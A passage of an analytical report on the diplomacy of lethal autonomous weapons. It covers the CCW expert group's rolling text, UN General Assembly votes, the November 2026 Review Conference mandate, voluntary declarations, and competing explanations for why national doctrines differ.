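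India concentrates on timing. Its ambassador argued that the technology is changing quickly, that rules must not obstruct legitimate research and peaceful uses, and that the experts should have more time to deliberate. A treaty written too early could indeed regulate the wrong thing. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System of the early 2000s used a laser sensor to look for the shapes of vehicles, while today's drones run image-recognition software on commercial computers. But a limit on how long and how widely a weapon may search would have restrained both.

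The most practical objection is that rivals might not join a treaty, or might join and cheat. Singapore's delegate called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but doubted it would work if the states best able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. Cheating would be hard to detect before a war, because a drone's autonomy depends on its software.

Experience with other weapons supports both sides. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has held up fairly well without an inspection system, though few armies badly wanted such lasers. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a closer comparison because armies actually used these mines. The United States never joined, yet its forces hardly used them for decades after 1991. But in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty can therefore influence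 countries outside it and still lose members when they feel threatened.

Some violations would be discovered in wartime. Ukrainian specialists could tell from captured V2U drones that the later ones had no radio link. If a treaty required a means of deactivation or a self-destruct timer, an enemy who recovered the wreckage could look for one. The evidence would come after the violation, and probably from a hostile source, but many rules of war have no better enforcement.

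Opponents also argue that autonomy could spare civilians. Russia's delegate spoke of big advantages for the humanitarian effects of weapons. American officials made a more detailed case in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, suggesting that munitions could deactivate themselves after a set time, that better sensors could identify targets more accurately, and that a robot could wait before firing because no soldier's life would depend on shooting first. These benefits are plausible, and an army without precise drones may use an artillery barrage instead.

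The argument is stronger against some proposals than others. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians could rule out using a precise one in a town where the alternative was a barrage. A treaty that required only limits on time, area and targets, and a way to deactivate the weapon, would leave most of the American examples legal. Neither side can cite good published combat data on whether autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than the weapons they replace.

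### From informal meetings to a draft text

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged governments to halt the development of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to discuss the subject, and they held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

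In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, reaffirming that international humanitarian law applies and that accountability cannot pass to machines. On the human role, it agreed only that interaction between people and machines "may take various forms" and should ensure lawful use, with its extent depending on the context and the weapon. Nearly every government could accept this because it required no changes from any of them.

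Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that delegations had put forward by the early 2020s, including a binding treaty, a non-binding document, clearer guidance on existing law, and no further legal measures. The 2021 Review Conference did not decide to negotiate a treaty. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on one.

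In November 2023 the CCW's parties compromised by telling the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while opponents could use them for a voluntary code or not use them at all. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 that delegates called the rolling text. The experts worked from it for the rest of their mandate, which included 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

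More governments wanted to negotiate as the text developed. Automated Decision Research counted 46 states that had called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations by the end of 2025, and 76 by 4 September 2026, an increase helped by a statement from the African group of CCW parties. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the convention, making up 55 percent of its 128 parties. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called the text "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

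Opponents were also very active. At the March 2026 session, Russia spoke more often than any other country, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Governments that didn't want the final text to become a treaty therefore did much to shape it.

### What the experts changed to reach consensus

The experts' *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, already had two tiers. The first would prohibit using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, including those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The second covered the rest, and its central sentence was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law.

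The draft also listed what governments "should" do to ensure such judgement and control:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through learning during the mission;
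- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures resemble the French committee's conditions and some of the ICRC's restrictions. They don't require a person to approve each attack, so a munition with no human in the loop could satisfy all of them. The draft was not binding, and it phrased the measures as recommendations by using the word "should".

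In den Bosch circulated a revised version on the morning of 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left. The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), includes his reasons for the main changes. He removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already had. He also changed a provision that had asked governments to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. The new version required only that people *can* understand them, because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

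Delegates discussed the paragraphs on the human role informally that evening, off the public record. On the last day they stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and adopted the report by consensus overnight. The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as delegates described it at the preparatory meeting a week later or the chair explained it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
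| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Weapons with effects that users can't anticipate or limit | A ban on their use | Brazil said the text no longer recognised this prohibition |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph |
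| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Cuba said the reference was gone |
| Weapons modified after approval | A new legal check after significant changes | The United States and France said this needed more work |

The September text subtly changed the wording on the human role. In the December phrase, "human" describes both judgement and control, but in "control and human judgment", the phrase that American, Brazilian and Turkish delegates all used for the September text, it describes only judgement. A government could therefore argue that software limits set in advance provide the control. France's delegate nevertheless understood the report to reaffirm that people exercise control over autonomous systems, so the change has not settled whether the control must be human.

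Turkey put its interpretation on the record before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said the words created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also insisted that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and denied that the provisions using "must" reflected customary law. Customary law can bind countries that have never signed a treaty, which helps explain why governments fight over the wording of a non-binding document.

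Brazil complained that the final text had also lost requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said were in every earlier version. The December 2025 draft did not include them, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants asked in January for them to be restored. They evidently were, because a delegation was still defending them at the September session. Brazil was therefore slightly wrong about the earlier versions, but right that the final text had lost the requirements.

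The experts did make progress on the definition, which had divided them for years. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that a weapon qualifies by what it "is capable of", not by its purpose or main function. Under his reading, South Korea's Super aEgis II gun would count even when a soldier has unlocked it and is firing by hand, because it can also fire by itself. Britain had feared that a definition based on capability would be this broad. But a weapon that falls under the definition is not banned and would only have to meet the rules for such weapons.

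The chair also explained the term "specific group of targets", which is very close to the Pentagon's "specific target group". It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. If they choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A swarm that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model would therefore count as autonomous. The explanation doesn't settle how long a formation remains the same group after its tanks have scattered. It is also not part of the agreed text, although Colombia wanted future work to build on it.

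The Dutch government welcomed a "significant breakthrough", according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an agreement by 128 countries, but consensus means only that nobody present objected. By the last morning, 53 states had spoken in the session's formal meetings. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations. Yet Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand accepted the weakened text as a basis for negotiations. They seem to have judged that they could try to restore what was missing later, but would have nothing to negotiate from without an agreed text.

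### The votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules have had much more success in New York, where a majority of the General Assembly can pass a resolution, though its resolutions on this subject are not binding. The totals below are from votes of the full Assembly.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against | Notable abstentions | American vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
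| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Israel, Turkey | For |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | India, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine | For |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States, Israel and three others | China, Turkey | Against |

The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution set up informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025. The text the Assembly adopted in 2025 went further, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" and putting the subject on the agenda for 2026.

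The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. It changed its vote on 6 November 2025, in the committee that handles disarmament, and repeated the new vote in the full Assembly in December. President Trump had returned to office by then, and his administration was much less willing to accept international limits on AI. The new resolution also mentioned negotiations, whereas earlier ones had mainly asked governments to report and consult. The new wording alone can't explain the US vote, because Britain and other allies that were also cautious about a treaty still voted in favour.

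The American defection made little difference to the vote totals. Supporters cast about 91 percent of the votes in 2023, 90 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. It mattered more for the Geneva talks, where the United States had joined Russia in opposing even a mention of future negotiations. Either country could block a decision there.

Voting for these resolutions also does not commit a state to signing a treaty. South Korea, for example, prefers to keep the talks in the CCW and include all the major powers. Pakistan and the other states that want a treaty voted the same way as governments that only wanted the discussion to continue.

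### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until after four in the morning on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly pressed for a binding protocol to the CCW. Halfway through, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

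The other totals measure different things. Automated Decision Research's count of 130 includes any state that had supported binding law at some point since the monitoring began, whether or not it belonged to the CCW. Its count of 76 covers states that would negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, some of which had not explicitly supported a binding instrument. All three counts come from the campaign's own monitoring, but the campaign would have to be very wrong about which states to include for there to be no majority.

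The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, according to Reuters's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules. Negotiators spent much of the last night on a handful of words, including "negotiate", which Russia would not accept.

JURIST reports that the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, gives the experts a mandate to draft the provisions of an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide this only after the drafting is finished.

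This is more than the 2023 mandate, which allowed the experts to formulate only elements of an instrument. It is also close to the United States' request in September for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. Austria and Brazil said then that they would not accept simply more deliberation. They got a mandate to draft an instrument, but no assurance that it will become law. The experts needed 30 days to agree on the elements. If they still meet for ten days a year, they will have 20 days to turn those elements into a complete instrument.

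Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Switzerland had wanted a binding instrument, so the compromise he defended was not its first choice. The ICRC had warned governments on 18 November to act immediately, and afterwards it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". An unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

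That diplomat was probably right. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the result as an opening, while JURIST describes it as a failure to agree on a treaty mandate. Both descriptions are accurate, but any of the 128 parties can still block the finished text in 2028. By then, weapons makers will have had two more years to develop their systems, and Russia's drones changed substantially in six months.

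A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could let others adopt one and stay out. By withholding consensus instead, they keep the rules from gaining the CCW's authority, which makes it harder to present those rules as a standard for everyone.

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should prepare for such a process. Supporters would get stronger rules sooner, but the main producers would probably not join. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which deals with amendments and additional protocols, before giving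 up on the convention.

### Voluntary rules: the Political Declaration and REAIM

In February 2023, the United States offered an alternative to a treaty, its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published a revised text that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Israel, but not China, Russia or India.

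The declaration covers all military AI, including weapons and decision-support software like Maven. Governments that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, conduct legal reviews, test systems throughout their life cycles, and train users to make "context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias. Governments should also be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon or require a person to approve attacks. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text omitted this.

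The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. These bring together governments, companies and researchers outside the UN. Each summit has produced a non-binding document:

| Summit | Document | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
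| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague document mostly promised further discussion, which may be why both the United States and China signed it. The Seoul document gave more detail on legal reviews and appropriate human involvement, and China did not endorse it. The A Coruña document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it. Russia has endorsed none of the three documents.

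The voluntary approach lets governments agree in months, cover targeting software that the Geneva talks leave out, and share practical knowledge about testing and training. An army that follows the Political Declaration might avoid some of the failures reported from Minab. But governments can ignore voluntary commitments without breaking any law, and nobody checks whether they comply.

Opponents of a treaty often say that it would be worthless without the major powers. The same objection can now also be made to voluntary rules. At the Review Conference in November 2026, the United States argued for voluntary norms over a treaty, nine months after it had declined to endorse the voluntary norms agreed in A Coruña.

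## Why the doctrines differ

The table compares twelve states as of late 2026. "No detailed public rule" means that outsiders have no published text like the Pentagon's directive to check the state's practice against.

| State | What its doctrine requires | What it fields | Diplomatic position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Human judgment, with no fixed minimum, and senior review of many autonomous weapons | Supervised ship defences and AI targeting software | Voluntary norms, no treaty |
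| China | No detailed public rule | Uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, autonomy unknown | A narrow ban, "when conditions are ripe" |
| Russia | No detailed public rule | Terminal guidance, and the V2U, which probably selects targets | No new law |
| Ukraine | A person verifies the target | Terminal guidance, and one reported trial with no human check | Abstained in 2024, reportedly open to a protocol in 2026 |
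| Israel | Analysts verify each target, and commanders weigh civilian harm | Targeting software and loitering munitions | No new law |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Ship-defence guns that can fire automatically | Existing law is a sufficient basis |
| France | Commanders set the limits, and no weapon may change its own rules of attack (advisory) | Remotely operated drones | Ban full autonomy, regulate the rest |
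| South Korea | Rules in preparation | AI surveillance, with a person deciding to shoot | Talks in the CCW, with all major powers |
| Turkey | No detailed public rule | Remotely piloted drones and the Kargu | No general ban while definitions are disputed |
| India | Reliable and safe AI, with no public rule on who selects targets | Israeli-designed loitering munitions | No binding treaty for now |
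| Pakistan | No detailed public rule | Remotely piloted armed drones | A binding treaty |
| Austria | No detailed public rule | No known offensive autonomous weapons | A binding treaty |

A country's doctrine, practice and diplomatic position often differ. American doctrine lets officials approve an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but no report shows American forces using one without human control. Israeli practice appears looser than Israeli policy, since officers described approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds. Ukraine's ministry requires a person to verify targets, yet Ukrainian drones routinely finish attacks after the pilot has lost contact. Chinese diplomats support a ban that would exempt almost every weapon the PLA might want. South Korea keeps a person in charge of shooting along its border but has not asked for a law requiring this.

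An explanation may therefore account for the differences in one column but not in another. Six explanations are common, and each leads to a prediction that a comparison of two countries could contradict.

### Immediate military need

Bondar and McAuliffe both trace the spread of autonomy in Ukraine to battlefield pressures. If need explains the differences between doctrines, a country under attack should field more autonomy than a safe one and also resist rules against it.

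The first half of the prediction holds for Ukraine and Austria, which face very different threats, but the second half does not. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, lists Ukraine among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in November. Russia, which is fighting the same war and faces the same jamming, would not accept even the word "negotiate". India and Pakistan also kept their opposing positions after fighting each other with drones in May 2025.

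Military need therefore explains much about the weapons armies deploy but little about how their diplomats vote. Ukraine may be open to a treaty because it depends on European governments that want one, or because it hopes to restrain Russia, but neither motive is documented.

Austria's record of humanitarian diplomacy explains its work for an AI weapons treaty better than the absence of a threat does. A safe country gives up little by supporting a treaty, but it could vote in favour and leave the work to others. Austria instead joined six other states in October 2026 in proposing 25 days of negotiations during 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). It had already helped lead the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

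### Technological lead or lag

News reports from Geneva often attribute the split to which countries have the weapons. The New Indian Express described the countries with the technology as reluctant to accept binding rules, and the Associated Press reported that leading developers such as Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions. *Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, which compares the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt, also tests the ability to build autonomous weapons as one of three factors. If this ability explains the split, states better able to build the weapons should be less willing to accept legal limits, and a state's position should change when its technology does.

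Counts of states give this some support. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a campaign guide, listed 129 of 195 countries in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. Among the 26 countries that spoke most in Geneva in March 2026, Automated Decision Research found 13 in favour, 8 that did not support an instrument and 5 undeclared. Opposition was about 6 percent among all countries and 31 percent among the most active. Countries with advanced weapons have more at stake and probably send larger delegations. But a government that wants to weaken a text also has to speak often, so frequent speaking may reflect opposition as much as capability.

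The United States is harder to explain by its technological position. It voted for the General Assembly's resolution in December 2024 and against the next one eleven months later. American technology improved over those months, but the country's lead did not change enough to explain the reversal. China is also difficult to explain this way, because it is probably ahead of Russia in most military AI and yet sounds more willing to discuss a protocol. Under China's definition of the weapons to be banned, however, it would give up little by agreeing to one.

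Lagging behind in military AI is an even weaker explanation, because a country that is behind may want a treaty to hold back the leaders or may refuse one until it has caught up. Pakistan's diplomacy fits the first pattern, and India's fits the second.

### Fear that rivals will cheat

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who study arms control, argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons invite an arms race, because each side fears what a faster enemy could do to it. Inspectors can't easily see how autonomous a drone is, which makes the fear worse. If this fear determined policy, two hostile neighbours would both refuse a treaty that nobody could verify.

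India and Pakistan are hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons, and only India refuses. Pakistan would have at least as much to lose from Indian cheating, because its economy is much smaller and it would struggle to catch up. It seems to have concluded that a rule India might break is better than no rule. Løvold reported that on Tuesday of the Review Conference, Pakistan's delegation said the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

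India and Pakistan fit an explanation based on relative strength better. India, the stronger neighbour, wants to keep its options, while Pakistan wants to limit them. India also measures itself against China, so a deal that restrained only India and Pakistan would not solve its larger problem. On 2 November 2026, a General Assembly committee passed a resolution from Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, with only India and Israel against. India cited cross-border security concerns, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Its objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore have as much to do with arms control in general as with AI.

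Pakistan was the first country to ask for a ban, in May 2013. Neither army had many such weapons until years later, so relative strength doesn't explain why Pakistan asked first. American drones had been striking targets in Pakistan since 2004, and the strikes had made remote killing a domestic political issue.

### Alliances

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in the 1980s that states fear being abandoned by their allies and may support an ally's position to prevent it. Armies that fight together also need compatible procedures. Both points suggest that allies' doctrines will converge, and that weaker allies will follow the strongest.

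Britain and France have converged in practice. Either could field the loitering munition in the earlier example after a commander had set its area, time and targets. Both want to keep fighting alongside the United States, but neither followed it when it turned against the General Assembly's resolution in 2025 or when it declined to endorse the voluntary principles agreed in A Coruña.

NATO allies also differ from each other. On 22 October 2026, France and Germany were among 50 states that asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, and Britain was not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). NATO membership can't explain that difference, but domestic institutions can explain part of it. The French ethics committee defined full autonomy narrowly, whereas British ministers refused to adopt any definition. France can therefore support a prohibition without giving up much,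 while Britain has no definition to limit what a prohibition would cover.

The diplomatic gap may be smaller than the October statement implied. Bot Mutiny, describing the conference a month later, listed France and Germany alongside Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Both accounts summarise *The Guardian*. France may have asked for a treaty mandate and settled for less when Russia refused, or one of the reports may have simplified France's position.

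### Domestic law, politics and civil-military relations

Kania's work on China is the clearest example of explaining doctrine by domestic politics. She traced the PLA's caution about autonomous weapons to the party's demand for obedience, and thought public opinion restrained America's armed forces more than China's. If domestic politics matters most, a country's policy should change when its government does, even if its enemies and equipment stay the same.

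The change of administration in the United States is close to a natural experiment, and the results matched the prediction. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration voted against a resolution similar to one that Biden's had supported, withdrew Biden's guidance on AI and nuclear weapons, and ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. Other factors may have contributed, since AI systems were improving quickly and the 2025 resolution mentioned future negotiations, but Britain voted for the resolution despite that wording.

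Party politics seems to affect how far the United States will go along with other governments, but to have much less influence on its view that commanders need discretion. The United States rejected new law in 2018 under Trump and offered voluntary rules as an alternative under Biden. The Pentagon kept its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", through three presidencies after 2012. American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Review Conference, while the US delegation in Geneva resisted a binding treaty.

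Public opinion is a poor guide to policy. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 percent of British respondents wanted an international treaty to control AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Britain still did not join the October statement. People may sincerely want a treaty without ever basing their vote on it.

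Opinion may also depend on how much a machine does. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes, predicts that support will be lower for lethal than for non-lethal uses of military AI, and lowest for systems that apply lethal force by themselves. If so, a question about "AI weapons" reveals little about what voters think of a navigation aid or a list of suggested targets.

### Arms industry and exports

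A manufacturer that has spent years developing an autonomous drone has an interest in keeping it legal. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that the robotics industry, with government support, might make autonomous weapons a fait accompli before anyone had agreed on rules. If commercial interests shape doctrine, large exporters should oppose binding law, and competition for customers should loosen human control.

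Israel, Turkey and the United States fit the first half. However, France exports far more arms than Britain, yet France joined the October call and Britain did not. Germany and Italy, also major exporters, joined too. The second half fails in the best-documented sale, where buyers of DODAAM's sentry gun wanted more human control than its designers had planned. It also fails in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the supplier asked for the stricter limit.

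Industry may have more influence over details, such as which munitions a definition leaves out, than over whether a government supports a treaty. A record of a company persuading a ministry to change a definition or an exemption would be better evidence of that influence. Without one, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is protecting its arms industry or wants the weapons for its own soldiers.

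### Whether practice sets the standard first

In all six explanations, governments choose a policy and armies then carry it out. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, argue that armies and engineers often settle the standard before diplomats define it. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) describes norms as standards of appropriateness. It distinguishes fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, which concern what works. Scholars had mostly studied how public debate produces fundamental norms and paid little attention to the procedural norms that grow out of designing, testing and using weapons.

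Applied to human control, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers give a task to a machine because it does the task faster.
2. Training and repetition make that arrangement routine.
3. The routine gives a vague phrase, such as "appropriate" judgment, its working meaning.
4. Diplomats start from that meaning, and governments reject definitions that would condemn equipment they already own.

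Their evidence in 2018 included an American test of boats that decided among themselves which would approach an unknown vessel, and another of 103 small drones flying as a swarm. They also cited the Harop, which its manufacturer advertised as able to search for, identify and attack targets autonomously. Media reports said that Azerbaijan had used one in a deadly attack on a bus in April 2016. This shows that autonomy was spreading, but not that anyone had lowered their standard. Most of the American systems were for defence, surveillance or reconnaissance, and the Harop can also follow an operator's commands.

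Air defence is better evidence, and it is central to Bode and Huelss's later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, which argues that decades of using air defence systems had already changed what counts as meaningful human control. In the debate about definitions, for example, Horowitz and Scharre rejected a proposal to require full awareness of the target area, partly because many countries already had supervised defensive weapons. They may have been right about the proposal, but they used established practice as a reason to reject a stricter standard, as the theory predicts.

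Targeting software could have the same effect. Bot Mutiny mentions media reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Officers who train at that pace for years may come to see a ten-minute review as unreasonable.

One good objection concerns an example that Bode and Huelss (2017) took from Herbert Lin, who wrote that unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War undermined agreed norms. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways. The practice therefore weakened enforcement of the rule but did not erase it. Another objection is that governments have outlawed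 weapons after long use, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and banned blinding lasers before armies had adopted them.

Practice can raise a standard as well as lower it, as DODAAM's customers showed. Policy also sometimes comes before the weapons, the reverse of what the theory suggests. The Pentagon wrote its policy in 2012, before it had the offensive weapons the policy would allow, and the French committee drew its line before France had any weapon that crossed it. A supporter of the theory could plausibly reply that ship-defence guns had already shaped both texts, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because some earlier weapon can nearly always be named as the cause. A stricter test would be to choose a practice in advance, such as Ukrainian pilots confirming targets a kilometre away, and check whether official definitions of "verification" later changed to accommodate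 it.

Bode, Huelss and three co-authors compared Chinese, Russian and American practices in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. They warned that without regulation such practices would continue to determine the level and quality of human control, but thought that a state or group of states could still create legal norms by leading a process outside the CCW. Bode's current project studies how everyday practices make norms (Ruigrok, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*), and is well suited to finding out whether the weapon or the wording changed first.

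### Comparative research on national positions

Recent comparisons classify governments' positions better than they explain them. Perrin and Zamani (2025), in *The Future of Warfare*, divide states into traditionalists, who rely on existing law; prohibitionists, who want a ban; and dualists, who would ban some uses and regulate others. They count Israel, the United States and Russia as traditionalists. France is clearly dualist. China is formally dualist but close to the traditionalists in practice.

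The same label also covers governments that behave very differently. Russia told the UN secretary-general that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions and that each state should set its own through legal reviews of new weapons. The United States also prefers national measures, but its directive is public. During the Review Conference, diplomats accused Russian delegates of deliberate stalling but said American delegates were looking for a consensus text.

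*Because We Take Our Values to War*, by Rangita de Silva de Alwis, uses a larger sample. It draws on a system that codes the position of every UN member state in several categories. Covering every state avoids the temptation to pick convenient examples, but coders can only classify what governments have said, which leaves out the first two columns of the table.

*Welcoming the "Killer Robot"* tried to explain the differences by testing humanitarian beliefs, democratic status and the ability to build the weapons, and found each hypothesis equally true. One reason may be that five countries are too few to separate three causes. Another is that a "position" has several parts. In the pairs above, need best explains what armies field, domestic institutions best explain how governments word their rules, and relative strength helps explain who wants a treaty. A study that combines these into one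 score for or against a ban would probably find some truth in every hypothesis.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise warned against a polarized debate and urged states to be as open as possible about their views.

### Few cases, secret rules and statements made for effect

Twelve countries are too few to decide between six explanations. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so most aren't found in any of the twelve. The countries also influence one another. Britain and France watch Washington, and India watches China, so the twelve aren't independent tests. Comparing two countries can show that an explanation is insufficient by itself, but not that a rival explanation is correct, because the two always differ in other ways. Austria, for example, is safer than Ukraine but also neutral, smaller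 and much less involved in making drones.

The column on doctrine omits rules of engagement, which armies keep secret and which may be stricter or looser than the published policy. A directive that permits a weapon to select targets has little effect if every commander's orders forbid it. Israel's official statement and the officers' accounts differ so sharply partly because outsiders cannot read the orders or the logs.

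Public positions are easier to collect but may be tactical. Stop Killer Robots (2024) warned that its short summaries of governments' submissions to the UN could not reflect every nuance. Even a complete transcript can mislead, since a delegate may be speaking to voters, allies or an opposing government. On the last day of the Review Conference, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports that other delegates suspected a tactic, since a negotiator who claims to have no authority can win concessions without offering any. The majority made a series of concessions that night, and nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the delegation really lacked those instructions.
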